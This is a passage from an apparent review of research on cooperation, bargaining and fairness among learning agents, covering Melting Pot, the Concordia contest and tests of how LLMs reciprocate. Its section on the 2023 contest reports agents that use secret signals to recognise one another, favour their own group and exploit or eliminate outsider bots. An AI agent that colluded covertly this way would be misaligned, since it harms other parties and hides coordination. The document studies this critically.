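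Agents with opposed principles scored 0.12 in one arrangement and 0.92 in the other. Stastny and colleagues do not explain the difference, but the joint-project example suggests that conflict arises only if the player who benefits less from cooperation is the one who wants equality. Testing only one arrangement could have missed the problem or exaggerated it.

Disagreement was somewhat more clear-cut in the experiments than it might be in practice. In the concert game, some agents trained to maximize total reward learned the equal outcome instead. The researchers discarded these agents. They also assumed that each agent knew its partner's rewards.

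### Agents that accept several standards

As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues propose a norm-adaptive policy, which can follow different standards in different circumstances. Their agent starts with one principle from a list of acceptable ones. If its partner seems to be following another principle, the agent picks again at random from the list. It punishes only behavior that it classes as defection after this check.

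In the concert game, flexible agents failed to coordinate only when their lists of principles had none in common. If there are two principles to choose from and agents notice every mismatch immediately, a flexible agent misses its partner once on average before they meet. In the asymmetric version of Coins, making one agent flexible raised the lowest score from 0.12 to either 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent was made flexible.

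The drawback of flexibility is that a stubborn partner can decide the terms. The table gives Ann's and Ben's average points per concert after they stop missing each other, or their averages if they never stop.

| | Ben accepts only Stravinsky | Ben accepts either |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann accepts only Bach** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Ann accepts either** | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

Choosing how flexible to be is itself a game of Chicken, because a player does better by being flexible with a stubborn partner and stubborn with a flexible one. Ann loses a point by becoming flexible when Ben already is. Stastny and colleagues' claim that accepting more principles leaves neither player worse off is therefore true when the partner is stubborn, but not when the partner is flexible.

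An agent limits the damage if it accepts only outcomes that some impartial principle recommends. A flexible Ann still gets 2 points from a stubborn Ben, while an unconditional cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma gets nothing from a defector. Stastny and colleagues describe a game with two equilibria, with payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11). No impartial principle favors the second, so an agent can refuse it without rejecting anyone's idea of fairness.

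### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

Stastny and colleagues argue that part of the trade-off follows from the definition of an equilibrium. Suppose that two utilitarian policies form an equilibrium with each other, and so do two egalitarian ones. If Ann then follows her principle while Ben follows his:

Ann's return ≤ her return if both follow Ben's principle

Ben's return ≤ his return if both follow Ann's principle

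If Ann could earn more than this, she would gain by abandoning Ben's principle when both were following it, so that pair of policies would not be an equilibrium. The same reasoning applies to Ben. (Stastny and colleagues state a stronger limit, the lower of each player's returns under the two principles. That follows if each player prefers its own principle, as in this example.)

In the concert game, the limits are 2 for Ann and 1 for Ben. If Ann is flexible, Ben can earn 2 at Stravinsky, which exceeds his limit and leaves him no reason to accept Bach. Better communication cannot remove this conflict, because Ben has a reason to insist on Stravinsky under any policy that rewards him for it.

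Ann and Ben can still do better than zero within these limits. If Ben insists on Stravinsky, Ann could join him at random half the time. Each would then average 1 point, which is no more than Ben would get at Bach, so insisting would gain him nothing. If they could coordinate, they could go to Bach together a third of the time, to Stravinsky together a third of the time, and deliberately go to different concerts the remaining third, which would give Ann an average of exactly 2 and Ben exactly 1.

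*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) shows when players would secure at least these amounts. In the model, each player submits a computer program that can read the other program's code. If the programs' default moves would lead to a wasteful outcome, the programs can renegotiate and switch to an outcome better for both players.

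They prove that a player expects to lose nothing by being willing to renegotiate at least up to a certain point. At that point, each player receives the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome, which is 2 for Ann and 1 for Ben. The players don't have to agree in advance on a particular improvement. The proof assumes that programs can read each other perfectly and that players don't expect others to punish them for being willing to renegotiate.

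DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that players may fail to improve on this point. Under their assumptions, players can avoid a complete breakdown but can still lose value by competing over the rest. Neural networks trained separately cannot normally verify each other's policies in this way, so the result is weaker evidence about how those networks would behave.

Another approach makes failed bargaining less harmful. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, give an agent an extra goal, such as preventing money from being burned. The agent should respond to a threat to burn money exactly as it would to a threat to harm its user. A partner can then threaten to burn money instead, which harms the user less if the partner follows through. Fine-tuning and added control programs worked better than simple prompting. The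 method does not settle which terms are fair.

### What theory can guarantee in repeated games

Powers and Shoham, in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, propose three requirements for a learner in a repeated game:

- **Targeted optimality:** with any partner from a chosen class, the learner earns almost as much as the best response would.
- **Compatibility:** with a copy of itself, it earns almost as much as in some equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both players.
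- **Safety:** with any partner, it earns almost its security value, the most it can guarantee itself.

The learner must meet these requirements with high probability after a limited learning period. Powers and Shoham's first algorithm does so for partners that choose their moves with fixed probabilities regardless of earlier play, which excludes tit-for-tat. The algorithm also always gave way to a bullying strategy in games like Chicken. The safety requirement allows this because giving way still earns the security value.

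Powers and Shoham's *Learning against opponents with bounded memory* extends the target class to partners that react to the last k rounds. If each player has two moves, there are 4ᵏ possible histories of that length, or 1,024 for five rounds and over a million for ten. The learning period therefore grows exponentially with the partner's memory.

The first requirement can be impossible to meet even when partners have short memories. If the class includes both grim trigger and unconditional cooperators, the learner can tell them apart only by defecting, after which grim trigger never cooperates again. Powers and Shoham suggest excluding such unforgiving partners or counting only what the learner can still earn after exploring.

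Compatibility applies only to copies of the same learner, which share a way of choosing among equilibria. Two different learners could each meet all three requirements and still keep choosing different concerts. Safety would then guarantee Ann only 1.33 points and Ben only 0.67, the amounts they can each secure by choosing at random with the right probabilities.

Powers and Shoham's tournament also showed that stubbornness can help or hurt. Their second algorithm, Manipulator, did best in nearly every type of game. But Godfather, a strategy that offers one deal and punishes refusal, did better in the prisoner's dilemma because it waited longer for partners to give in. The same stubbornness lowered its score in games where it had to adapt.

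### Adding protection against exploitation

*Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games* (DiGiovanni and Tewari, 2021) presents an algorithm called LAFF (Lead and Follow Fairly) that adapts to its partner but does not reward bullying. The paper defines a fair split as the one that maximizes the smaller of the two players' gains over their security values.

| Partner | What it does | What LAFF earns in the long run |
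|---|---|---|
| Bounded memory | Follows a fixed rule based on recent rounds | The best possible payoff, if that is at least fair |
| Follower | Learns a best response to steady play if the deal meets its own standard | The fair payoff if the partner demands fairness, or the best enforceable deal if the partner accepts anything |
| Adversarial | Anything | The security value, if the partner gets clearly less than its fair share from LAFF's defensive play |

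LAFF starts with the approach that could earn the most and moves to the next when its average reward falls short of a target. It first tries to learn a best response, then to bully the partner, then to enforce the fair split, and finally to play defensively. If it finds signs that the partner is exploiting it while it is learning or defending, it switches to enforcing the fair split.

DiGiovanni and Tewari prove that LAFF's total shortfall over T rounds grows roughly in proportion to T^(2/3), so its average shortfall per round halves when the game becomes about eight times longer. They also prove that, with high probability, an exploitative partner with bounded memory cannot average more than its fair share over a long game.

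The guarantee protects LAFF's own payoff but doesn't make it share payoffs evenly. In DiGiovanni and Tewari's version of Chicken, each player would get 0.625 by taking turns. With a follower that accepts any terms, LAFF learns to play for a payoff of 1, which leaves the follower with 0.25.

In tests, eight algorithms played 11 games of 200,000 rounds. A bullying algorithm averaged 0.91 against an ordinary Q-learner, which earned 0.63. With LAFF in the Q-learner's place, the bully earned 0.61 and LAFF earned 0.49. Resisting therefore lowered LAFF's payoff by 0.14 compared with giving in, but it lowered the bully's by 0.30. Two copies of LAFF playing each other earned 0.77 and 0.74, and no other algorithm in the pool did better against LAFF. However, the theory did not fully hold in games of this length. In three games, LAFF kept falling short against a Q-learner and a forgiving form of tit-for-tat.

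The guarantee is weaker when a partner has a different standard of fairness. In the concert game, LAFF's definition of fairness gives Ann 2.44 and Ben 1.78, which requires both to go to Bach in two rounds out of nine. Suppose LAFF plays as Ann, and Ben always goes to Stravinsky because he wants equal payoffs. His offer of 2 points each is below LAFF's threshold, so LAFF would keep going to Bach two rounds in nine. Both would average 1.56 instead of 2, although both follow an egalitarian principle.

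DiGiovanni and Tewari acknowledge that a fixed threshold may prevent cooperation with partners that follow other reasonable standards. They suggest adding more ways of leading a partner to a deal, each based on a different standard.

No algorithm can perform well with every adaptive partner. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (2022) considers a learner that chooses from a list of strategies. In some games, whatever the learner does, some partner from a broad adaptive class can make it earn less than the best strategy on the list would.

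*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) proposes that learners minimize a measure of regret that takes the partner's reactions into account. The usual measure is how much more a player could have earned if its partner's moves had stayed the same, so defecting against tit-for-tat always looks better than cooperating. The new measure helps a learner see the benefits of cooperation, but it does not determine which terms of cooperation to choose when players expect different ones.

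### What a training pool can teach

An agent cannot learn to handle a different standard of fairness from training partners who all share one. If every Ben in Ann's training pool goes to Stravinsky, she learns to go there too and gets no practice with a Ben who prefers Bach, even if her partners differ widely in skill or style.

Mixing partners with different standards helps only if they also differ in how firmly they insist on them. Suppose a share f of the pool gives way to Ann and the rest always go to Stravinsky. Always choosing Bach earns her 4f on average, and always choosing Stravinsky earns 2. If more than half the pool gives way, a simple learner does better by insisting on Bach, but then scores nothing with a stranger who insists on Stravinsky.

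If Ann has a memory, she can do better by insisting at first and giving way only if her partner does not. She would earn nearly 4 with the flexible partners and nearly 2 with the stubborn ones. This is a best response to the pool, but a new partner could exploit it by holding out. Two agents trained this way would also waste rounds waiting for each other to give way. To discourage holding out, the designer would need a policy that makes it unprofitable, such as Ann joining a stubborn Ben only half the time.

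Recent training methods often build in a common standard. In *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Lemlouma (2026) train a group of agents on one objective, with a setting that shifts it from maximizing total reward towards equalizing outcomes. This improved results in the river-cleaning and apple-harvesting games, but agents trained with different settings might follow conflicting standards if paired.

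A pool of co-players can also look more varied than it is. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) tests a language-model seller with a "diverse" pool of three buyers, all checkpoints from a single training run. The buyers may bargain differently, but they all learned from the same objective.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) found that language models judged the same cooperative and selfish acts by different social norms. However, most model families were moving towards a similar norm, which might reduce disagreement between newer models. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of 12 agents repeatedly decided how much to give each other. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents and fell among GPT-4o agents. Each group used a single model,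 so the experiment does not show what happens when agents with different norms meet.

*Sharing the Road* (2026), the closest recent test, had language models bargain on behalf of autonomous and human-driven vehicles. It varied the agents' objectives and ran 135 trials for each combination.

| Objectives | Agreements | Average rounds of bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| Both aggressive | 31.85% | 3.77 |
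| Only human-driven side fair | 54.81% | 2.82 |
| Only autonomous side fair | 83.70% | 1.77 |
| Both fair | 99.26% | 1.10 |

The result again depended on which side had which objective. But the mixed pairs combined a fair agent with an aggressive one, so the experiment does not test agents with conflicting ideas of fairness. A high agreement rate also does not guarantee good terms, since only 98 of the 134 agreements between fair agents met the researchers' standard for road use.

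*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) tests a model against the recorded choices of human players. Each player assigns every disk on a board to itself or to the other player. If the two agree on a disk, the chosen player gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose 20% of it. Every division without a disputed disk is an equilibrium, so there are many possible terms. GPT-OSS-120B performed about as well as a cooperative player. The test measured how well the model anticipated human choices. It could not show whether the two sides would resolve a dispute, because the recorded players could not respond to the model.

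Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* that language models accurately described a partner's preferences but did not reliably use that knowledge to get better deals. The opening offers largely determined the final agreement. A model might therefore recognize that a partner has a different standard of fairness and still bargain poorly over it.

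People may also bargain more aggressively with models once they recognize that the models concede too readily. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) suggests this but did not test it, because it did not have people bargain with models. In the study, people bargaining with each other consistently proposed fair trades, while language models bargaining with each other tended to concede.

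As of early December 2026, no one appears to have repeated Stastny and colleagues' experiment with language models trained separately to follow different standards of fairness.

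## Results from benchmarks and contests with unfamiliar partners

Most experiments with reciprocating agents test one training method in a few games. Benchmarks and contests cover many more methods and games, but their scores are harder to interpret. A low score may mean that an agent defected against willing cooperators, that its partners exploited it, or that it never learned the game. Flaws in the scoring may also produce high scores.

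### Melting Pot's first results

In 2021, Leibo and colleagues trained agents in 21 Melting Pot games with three learning algorithms, A3C, OPRE and V-MPO. Selfish agents received their own rewards, while shared-reward agents each received the group's average reward, which turned training into a common-payoff game. The agents in each game trained only with one another and then played with the held-out bots.

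The table gives the focal players' average reward for two of the algorithms. Bach or Stravinsky is a version of the concert game, and the exploiter is the agent that trained directly on the test.

| Game and co-players | A3C, selfish | A3C, shared | OPRE, selfish | OPRE, shared | Exploiter | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt: self-play | 29.8 | 26.0 | 29.5 | 41.6 | – | 1.2 |
| Stag Hunt: one agent among stag hunters | 34.2 | 20.9 | 34.1 | 16.4 | 65.9 | 2.7 |
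| Stag Hunt: one agent among hare hunters | 28.6 | 6.6 | 26.4 | 2.4 | 54.4 | 1.3 |
| Bach or Stravinsky: self-play | 10.8 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 10.6 | – | 0.4 |
| Bach or Stravinsky: among Bach players | 8.3 | 1.9 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 14.9 | 0.1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: self-play | 7.1 | 20.0 | 7.1 | 22.8 | – | 0.9 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: six agents with two defectors | 7.4 | 6.3 | 7.3 | 6.6 | 7.8 | 0.5 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: one agent among cooperators | 30.9 | 5.7 | 28.2 | 5.5 | 55.7 | 1.9 |

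In Stag Hunt and Bach or Stravinsky, the shared-reward agents did about as well as the selfish ones or better in self-play, but much worse than them with unfamiliar partners. On Melting Pot's scale from 0 to 1, the shared-reward OPRE agent scored 0.02 among hare hunters, while the selfish one scored 0.47.

Leibo and colleagues explain that the shared-reward agents had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. This is partly right for Stag Hunt, where the agents were unprepared for partners that would not cooperate but were not exploited by them. An agent that keeps hunting stag among hare hunters earns almost nothing. But with the payoffs that Madhushani and colleagues give for this game, a hare hunter earns 2 whatever its partner does, so it gains nothing from the stag hunter's loss.

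The explanation fits Bach or Stravinsky even less well, because the bots there don't defect. They all choose the same concert every time, so a newcomer only has to choose it too. The low scores seem more likely to come from clashing conventions, as in common-payoff games. V-MPO agents also did badly among Bach players, whichever reward they had trained on.

Defectors also can't be the reason shared-reward agents earned less than selfish ones among stag hunters, who are ideal partners for a cooperator. Leibo and colleagues mention a general problem that may have contributed. When every agent receives the group's average reward, an agent gets credit for what the others do and may learn to do little itself. Doing little would matter more in a test that counts only the agent's own reward.

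The prisoner's dilemma gives clearer signs of exploitation. Shared-reward agents earned about three times as much as selfish agents in self-play, but when two defectors joined six of them, their average return fell by more than two thirds. Something similar happened in Commons Harvest, where overpicking stops apples from growing back. Shared-reward OPRE agents averaged 64.0 in self-play and 10.4 when six greedy bots, which also fired at other players, joined ten of them. Selfish OPRE agents earned about 16 in both cases. They lost nothing to the newcomers because they had already stripped the orchard themselves. (Random agents earned 30 in self-play, presumably because they picked the apples more slowly.)

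These figures would be stronger evidence if they came with the bots' own returns. Leibo and colleagues published bot returns only for tests in which the focal players were not the majority, which leaves out both of these cases.

Selfish agents did better than shared-reward agents across the whole benchmark, partly because they defected against cooperators, which is scored as success with unfamiliar partners. In the prisoner's dilemma, a selfish A3C agent earned 30.9 among unconditional cooperators, more than four times its self-play return.

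### Cleanup and the second benchmark

In Cleanup, selfish agents earned no reward in self-play with any of the three algorithms, because none of them cleaned the river and so no apples grew. Shared-reward agents averaged 36.9 with A3C, 72.8 with OPRE and 188.6 with V-MPO.

The shared-reward V-MPO agents lost much of that success when four of them played with three bots that never clean, averaging 28.4. The bots may have eaten most of the apples, but the agents could also score badly without the bots. When copies of a single V-MPO agent filled all seven places, they averaged only 13.5, so the original group probably relied on particular members to clean. A random draw of four agents could have left those members out. Still, the selfish agents and the exploiter did worse, all earning zero in the same test.

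Leibo and colleagues conclude that a good agent would have to balance its own interest against the group's depending on the situation. They trained each combination of algorithm, reward and game only once, so chance may account for some of the smaller differences in their results.

Agapiou and colleagues used three runs for each combination in Melting Pot 2.0. Shared-reward agents again did worse overall, and were again the only ones to do significantly better than random play in Cleanup. But this time they did best in the prisoner's dilemma, two versions of Commons Harvest, and Stag Hunt, where the earlier result was reversed.

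The reason is hard to identify because both the benchmark and the algorithms had changed. The new benchmark included two-player versions of these games and more than three times as many test scenarios. The researchers had also retuned the algorithms and added a reward-rescaling component to two of them. A3C, now renamed, rose from last to first among the three algorithms. Because the ranking changes this much with the training details and the choice of bots, it is weak evidence about shared reward in general.

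Unconditional cooperators can score well in the prisoner's dilemma when they are the majority, so the shared-reward agents' higher scores don't show that they had learned to reciprocate.

### The 2023 contest

The Melting Pot contest let outside teams try to do better than these standard algorithms. Trivedi and colleagues chose four games:

- an eight-player prisoner's dilemma;
- Cleanup, with seven players;
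- Territory, in which nine players earn rewards by claiming walls and can permanently eliminate each other;
- Allelopathic Harvest, in which sixteen players plant berries of three colors. Berries ripen faster when one color dominates, but players disagree about which color they prefer.

More than 100 teams took part. Twenty-three reached the final evaluation on 51 held-out scenarios, and eight of them scored above the best earlier baseline.

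The winning team wrote a separate set of rules for each game instead of training its agents, and improved the rules by watching how they performed in different scenarios. In the prisoner's dilemma, its agents looked first for red tokens, which another team described as the "defect" tokens. In an analysis of eight entries, the winner was rated the weakest at this game. It won because the ranking averaged all four games, and the top two entries both did extremely well in some and badly in others.

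Many high-ranked entries left the background bots with low returns, a particular problem with hand-written rules. Beating the baseline meant earning more with unfamiliar partners, and some entries did so at their partners' expense.

### Cooperating within the group against outsiders

Some entries' agents cooperated well with each other but treated all other agents as opponents. Trivedi and colleagues describe a video of Territory in which two focal agents worked together to eliminate the only bot nearby and then shared the land peacefully.

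To do this, agents have to identify the members of their group. The winning entry's agents began Territory with a fixed routine of turning and firing a harmless beam that claims walls. They treated neighbors that did not perform the routine as outsiders and later tried to get them within firing range. Another team's agents identified each other by first coloring only the middle of their walls.

In Cleanup, agents from some entries lined up at an agreed place at the start. The winning entry then assigned the two agents nearest the water to clean and the others to eat. Agents could also use the line to exploit bots that clean only when others do. They cleaned until the bots joined in, then went back to eating apples. The organizers note that this does not necessarily harm the group as a whole, but it leaves the bots with more of the work.

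In the prisoner's dilemma, one team wrote that the ideal strategy was to cooperate with focal players and defect against the bots. It could not use the images to tell them apart, so it trained its agents to cooperate with everyone. Another team fixed each agent as a cooperator or a defector at the start, and barred the defectors from starting encounters so that they would not harm their own side. A third team wrote a reciprocator, which looked for cooperation and switched to defecting after repeated defections.

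The scoring made favoritism profitable. Suppose six focal players share the prisoner's dilemma with two unconditional cooperators, and every player meets each of the other seven equally often. With payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, the average points per meeting are:

| Focal players' policy | Focal players earn | The two cooperators earn |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate with everyone | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Defect against everyone | 2.14 | 0.43 |
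| Cooperate only with their own group | 3.57 | 0.43 |

If the two outsiders always defect, favoring the group still earns 2.43 points, compared with 2.14 for cooperating with everyone. The first Melting Pot benchmark included a test with this mix of six focal players and two cooperators. Leibo and colleagues write that a focal population would do well to defect against the cooperators if it could identify them, but their trained agents apparently could not. Shared-reward agents averaged between 11.9 and 13.8 in this test, more than the exploiter's 11.5. A hand-written opening routine solves this identification problem in a few steps.

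An agent that relies on a secret signal to decide when to cooperate will defect against strangers, whether they are hostile or willing to cooperate, even though it looks like a conditional cooperator in self-play. A reciprocator responds to what its partner does, so a stranger can earn its cooperation.

People designed the clearest examples of such favoritism, so the contest doesn't show that reinforcement learning produces it on its own. Trivedi and colleagues had assumed that trained agents would not exploit the distinction between focal players and bots, and had not considered hand-written agents. They found less favoritism in the trained entries. But one team that trained its agents gave up on favoritism only because recognition was too difficult, so trained agents with better perception might show it.

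The organizers concluded that they should have ranked entries on each game separately, made the hidden scenarios more varied, and used several measures of social welfare instead of the focal return alone. They could also have filled the focal positions with agents from different teams, so that a signal known only to one team would have been of little use.

### Inferring abilities from contest scores

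Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, tried to find out which abilities explained the contest results. The organizers had labeled each of the 51 scenarios with which of 16 demands it made, such as reciprocity, forgiveness or following a convention. The researchers kept seven of these demands and fitted a separate statistical model to each entry.

The model gives an entry a probability θ of meeting each demand when it is present. A further probability ρ, the "base chance", stands in for every demand that is absent. The expected score in a scenario, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is the product of seven numbers:

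expected score = Πⱼ [θⱼ if demand j is present, ρ if it is absent]

Suppose an entry has a base chance of 0.95 and a reciprocity ability of 0.6. Its expected score is 0.95⁷ = 0.70 in a scenario with none of the seven demands, and 0.95⁶ × 0.6 = 0.44 in one that demands only reciprocity.

High-scoring entries had clearly higher base chances, so they did especially well in scenarios with none of these demands. Some lower-scoring entries had higher estimates for reciprocity and convention following than some of the top entries. Tešić and colleagues think the top teams plausibly gained much of their advantage in scenarios that did not reward cooperation.

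The formula produces part of this result. Even in a scenario with one demand, six of the seven factors equal the base chance, so an entry with a base chance of 0.85 has an expected score of at most 0.38, however high its ability. Any entry with high scores in most scenarios must therefore have a high base chance, whether or not it cooperates well. The finding that weaker entries sometimes had stronger reciprocity is more informative, because the formula does not guarantee it.

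The annotations are also a weak basis for the profiles. Partner choice, time pressure and ostracism all occurred in exactly the same scenarios, and teaching and sanctioning also occurred together, so the data could not separate the demands within either group. Some demands appeared in only a few scenarios. The researchers also dropped demands that were not associated with lower scores, so they chose the categories partly by using the scores that the categories were supposed to explain. The model ignores differences between the four games, so an entry that is simply bad at one game may appear to lack the abilities that game often requires. The model also predicted scores poorly for several entries, which the researchers left out of the profiles.

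The model also estimates abilities from the focal players' own returns, which could be misleading. In one prisoner's dilemma test from the 2021 benchmark, a single agent joined seven bots that cooperate until partners have defected on them twice, and then defect against everyone. A selfish A3C agent scored 52.3, close to the exploiter's 60.8, while a shared-reward agent scored 8.7. The selfish agent's low return in self-play suggests that it had learned to defect, and it could apparently gain from defecting on several of the seven bots before retaliation spread. Judged by its score, it would seem to handle reciprocators well.

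### The Concordia contest for language-model agents

The next contest used conversation instead of grid worlds. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on agents from 25 teams. The agents acted in text stories, and a language model called the game master decided what happened after each action.

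Every agent ran on the same model, Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters, so richer teams could not win by using a larger one. The teams wrote only the surrounding code, which could store memories, make calculations and build prompts for the model. The contest therefore tested prompting and program design, and no entry trained a language model against a population.

In one of the five kinds of game, contestants on a reality show talked before playing the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken or Stag Hunt. In the others, friends had to agree on a pub, merchants haggled over fruit, workers decided whether to strike, and two villages negotiated a defensive alliance. The bots included naive altruists, stubborn characters and conditional cooperators.

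To avoid one flaw of the earlier contest, the organizers mostly chose scenarios in which an agent could do well only by finding gains for both sides. They added some uncooperative groups to see whether agents would adapt. In the 14 held-out scenarios, agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from the lowest possible score to the highest. Only five agents did significantly better than a simple baseline called the rational agent.

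When a scenario called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behavior, each of these requirements lowered the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. The best agents outperformed the baseline mainly at persuasion, while the lowest-scoring agents were poor at discouraging antisocial behavior. The organizers labelled the scenarios before the contest began, so the results could not influence the labels. With only 14 scenarios, however, it is difficult to separate the effect of a requirement from everything else that made a scenario hard.

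Many agents lost track of their goals, drifted away from the task or made selfish choices that did not match the strategy in their code. These failures are more basic than a lack of reciprocity, and Smith and colleagues often trace them to the underlying model, which was small even for 2024. Several teams also reported much higher scores in the public scenarios than in the hidden ones, a sign that they had fitted their agents to the public ones.

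The low average therefore mainly reflects the agents' missed opportunities to cooperate. The published averages combine the uncooperative groups with the rest, so readers can't tell from them how often partners exploited the agents.

In the final round, the five best entries played with one another and with the baseline. The organizers ranked agents by Elo rating, a system from chess in which a larger gap between two players' ratings means the higher-rated player is expected to win more often.

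| Agent | Rank with held-out bots | Rating | Rank among finalists | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in2ai_megamind | 1 | 1588 | 6 | 1433 |
| fluffyagent | 2 | 1577 | 2 | 1538 |
| SSCT_super_agent | 3 | 1566 | 4 | 1476 |
| taehun_cgcal | 4 | 1564 | 1 | 1561 |
| loss_aversion_agent | 5 | 1562 | 3 | 1533 |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 16 | 1477 | 5 | 1459 |

The agent that did best with the organizers' bots came last among the finalists, behind even the baseline, although both groups were new to it. The 128-point gap between the first and last finalists is modest, corresponding to an expected win rate of about 68% for the higher-rated agent. Ratings based on so few agents can also change with small differences in play. Smith and colleagues do not report whether the agent fell to last because it refused to cooperate with the other finalists or because they took advantage of it.

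### Prompted language models in 2026

Larger models have since done much better at basic reciprocity, at least in simple games. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games, using the models as released, with only written instructions. In the games that test cooperation, it measured how often each model cooperated after its partner cooperated and how often it did so after its partner defected. The difference, in percentage points, is the model's degree of reciprocity, r.

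| Model | After cooperation | After defection | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 88.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | 83.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 74.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | 70.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 1.1 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | −7.9 |

The first four models are strong reciprocators. A player that always defects would gain little from Claude Opus 4.6, even though the model nearly always cooperates in the first round. If the model kept to these rates in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, the defector would earn about 16 points, compared with 30 if both players always cooperated.

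GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano defected against almost everyone, including partners that had just cooperated. LLaMA 3.3 70B cooperated slightly more often after a partner defected than after a partner cooperated. At those rates of cooperation, a partner would average 1.9 points per round by always defecting and 0.4 by always cooperating, which gives partners an incentive to exploit the model.

Models with similar average cooperation rates can behave differently at the end of a game. The instructions stated that a game had ten rounds. In the last round, when nobody can retaliate, Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated, although it had cooperated more than half the time in every earlier round. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in the last round 57% of the time. A partner that trusted Gemini to the end would lose the last round, but a single round has little effect on the cooperation rate for the whole game.

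The study's best-known figure, a range of cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, is less reliable than its findings on how models responded to particular moves. Nine of the more advanced models, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only against fixed strategies. The other 16, including GPT-5 Nano, also played against each other, so part of the difference may come from the partners. The nine models also played only one trial for each game and strategy.

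Results for one model also poorly predict results for its successor. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while at Google it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash.

Further training can change a model's behavior just as sharply. Piche and colleagues found that selfish self-play turned fairly cooperative models into defectors. A prompted model that cooperates with strangers may stop doing so once its developer trains it to maximize its own reward in the same games.
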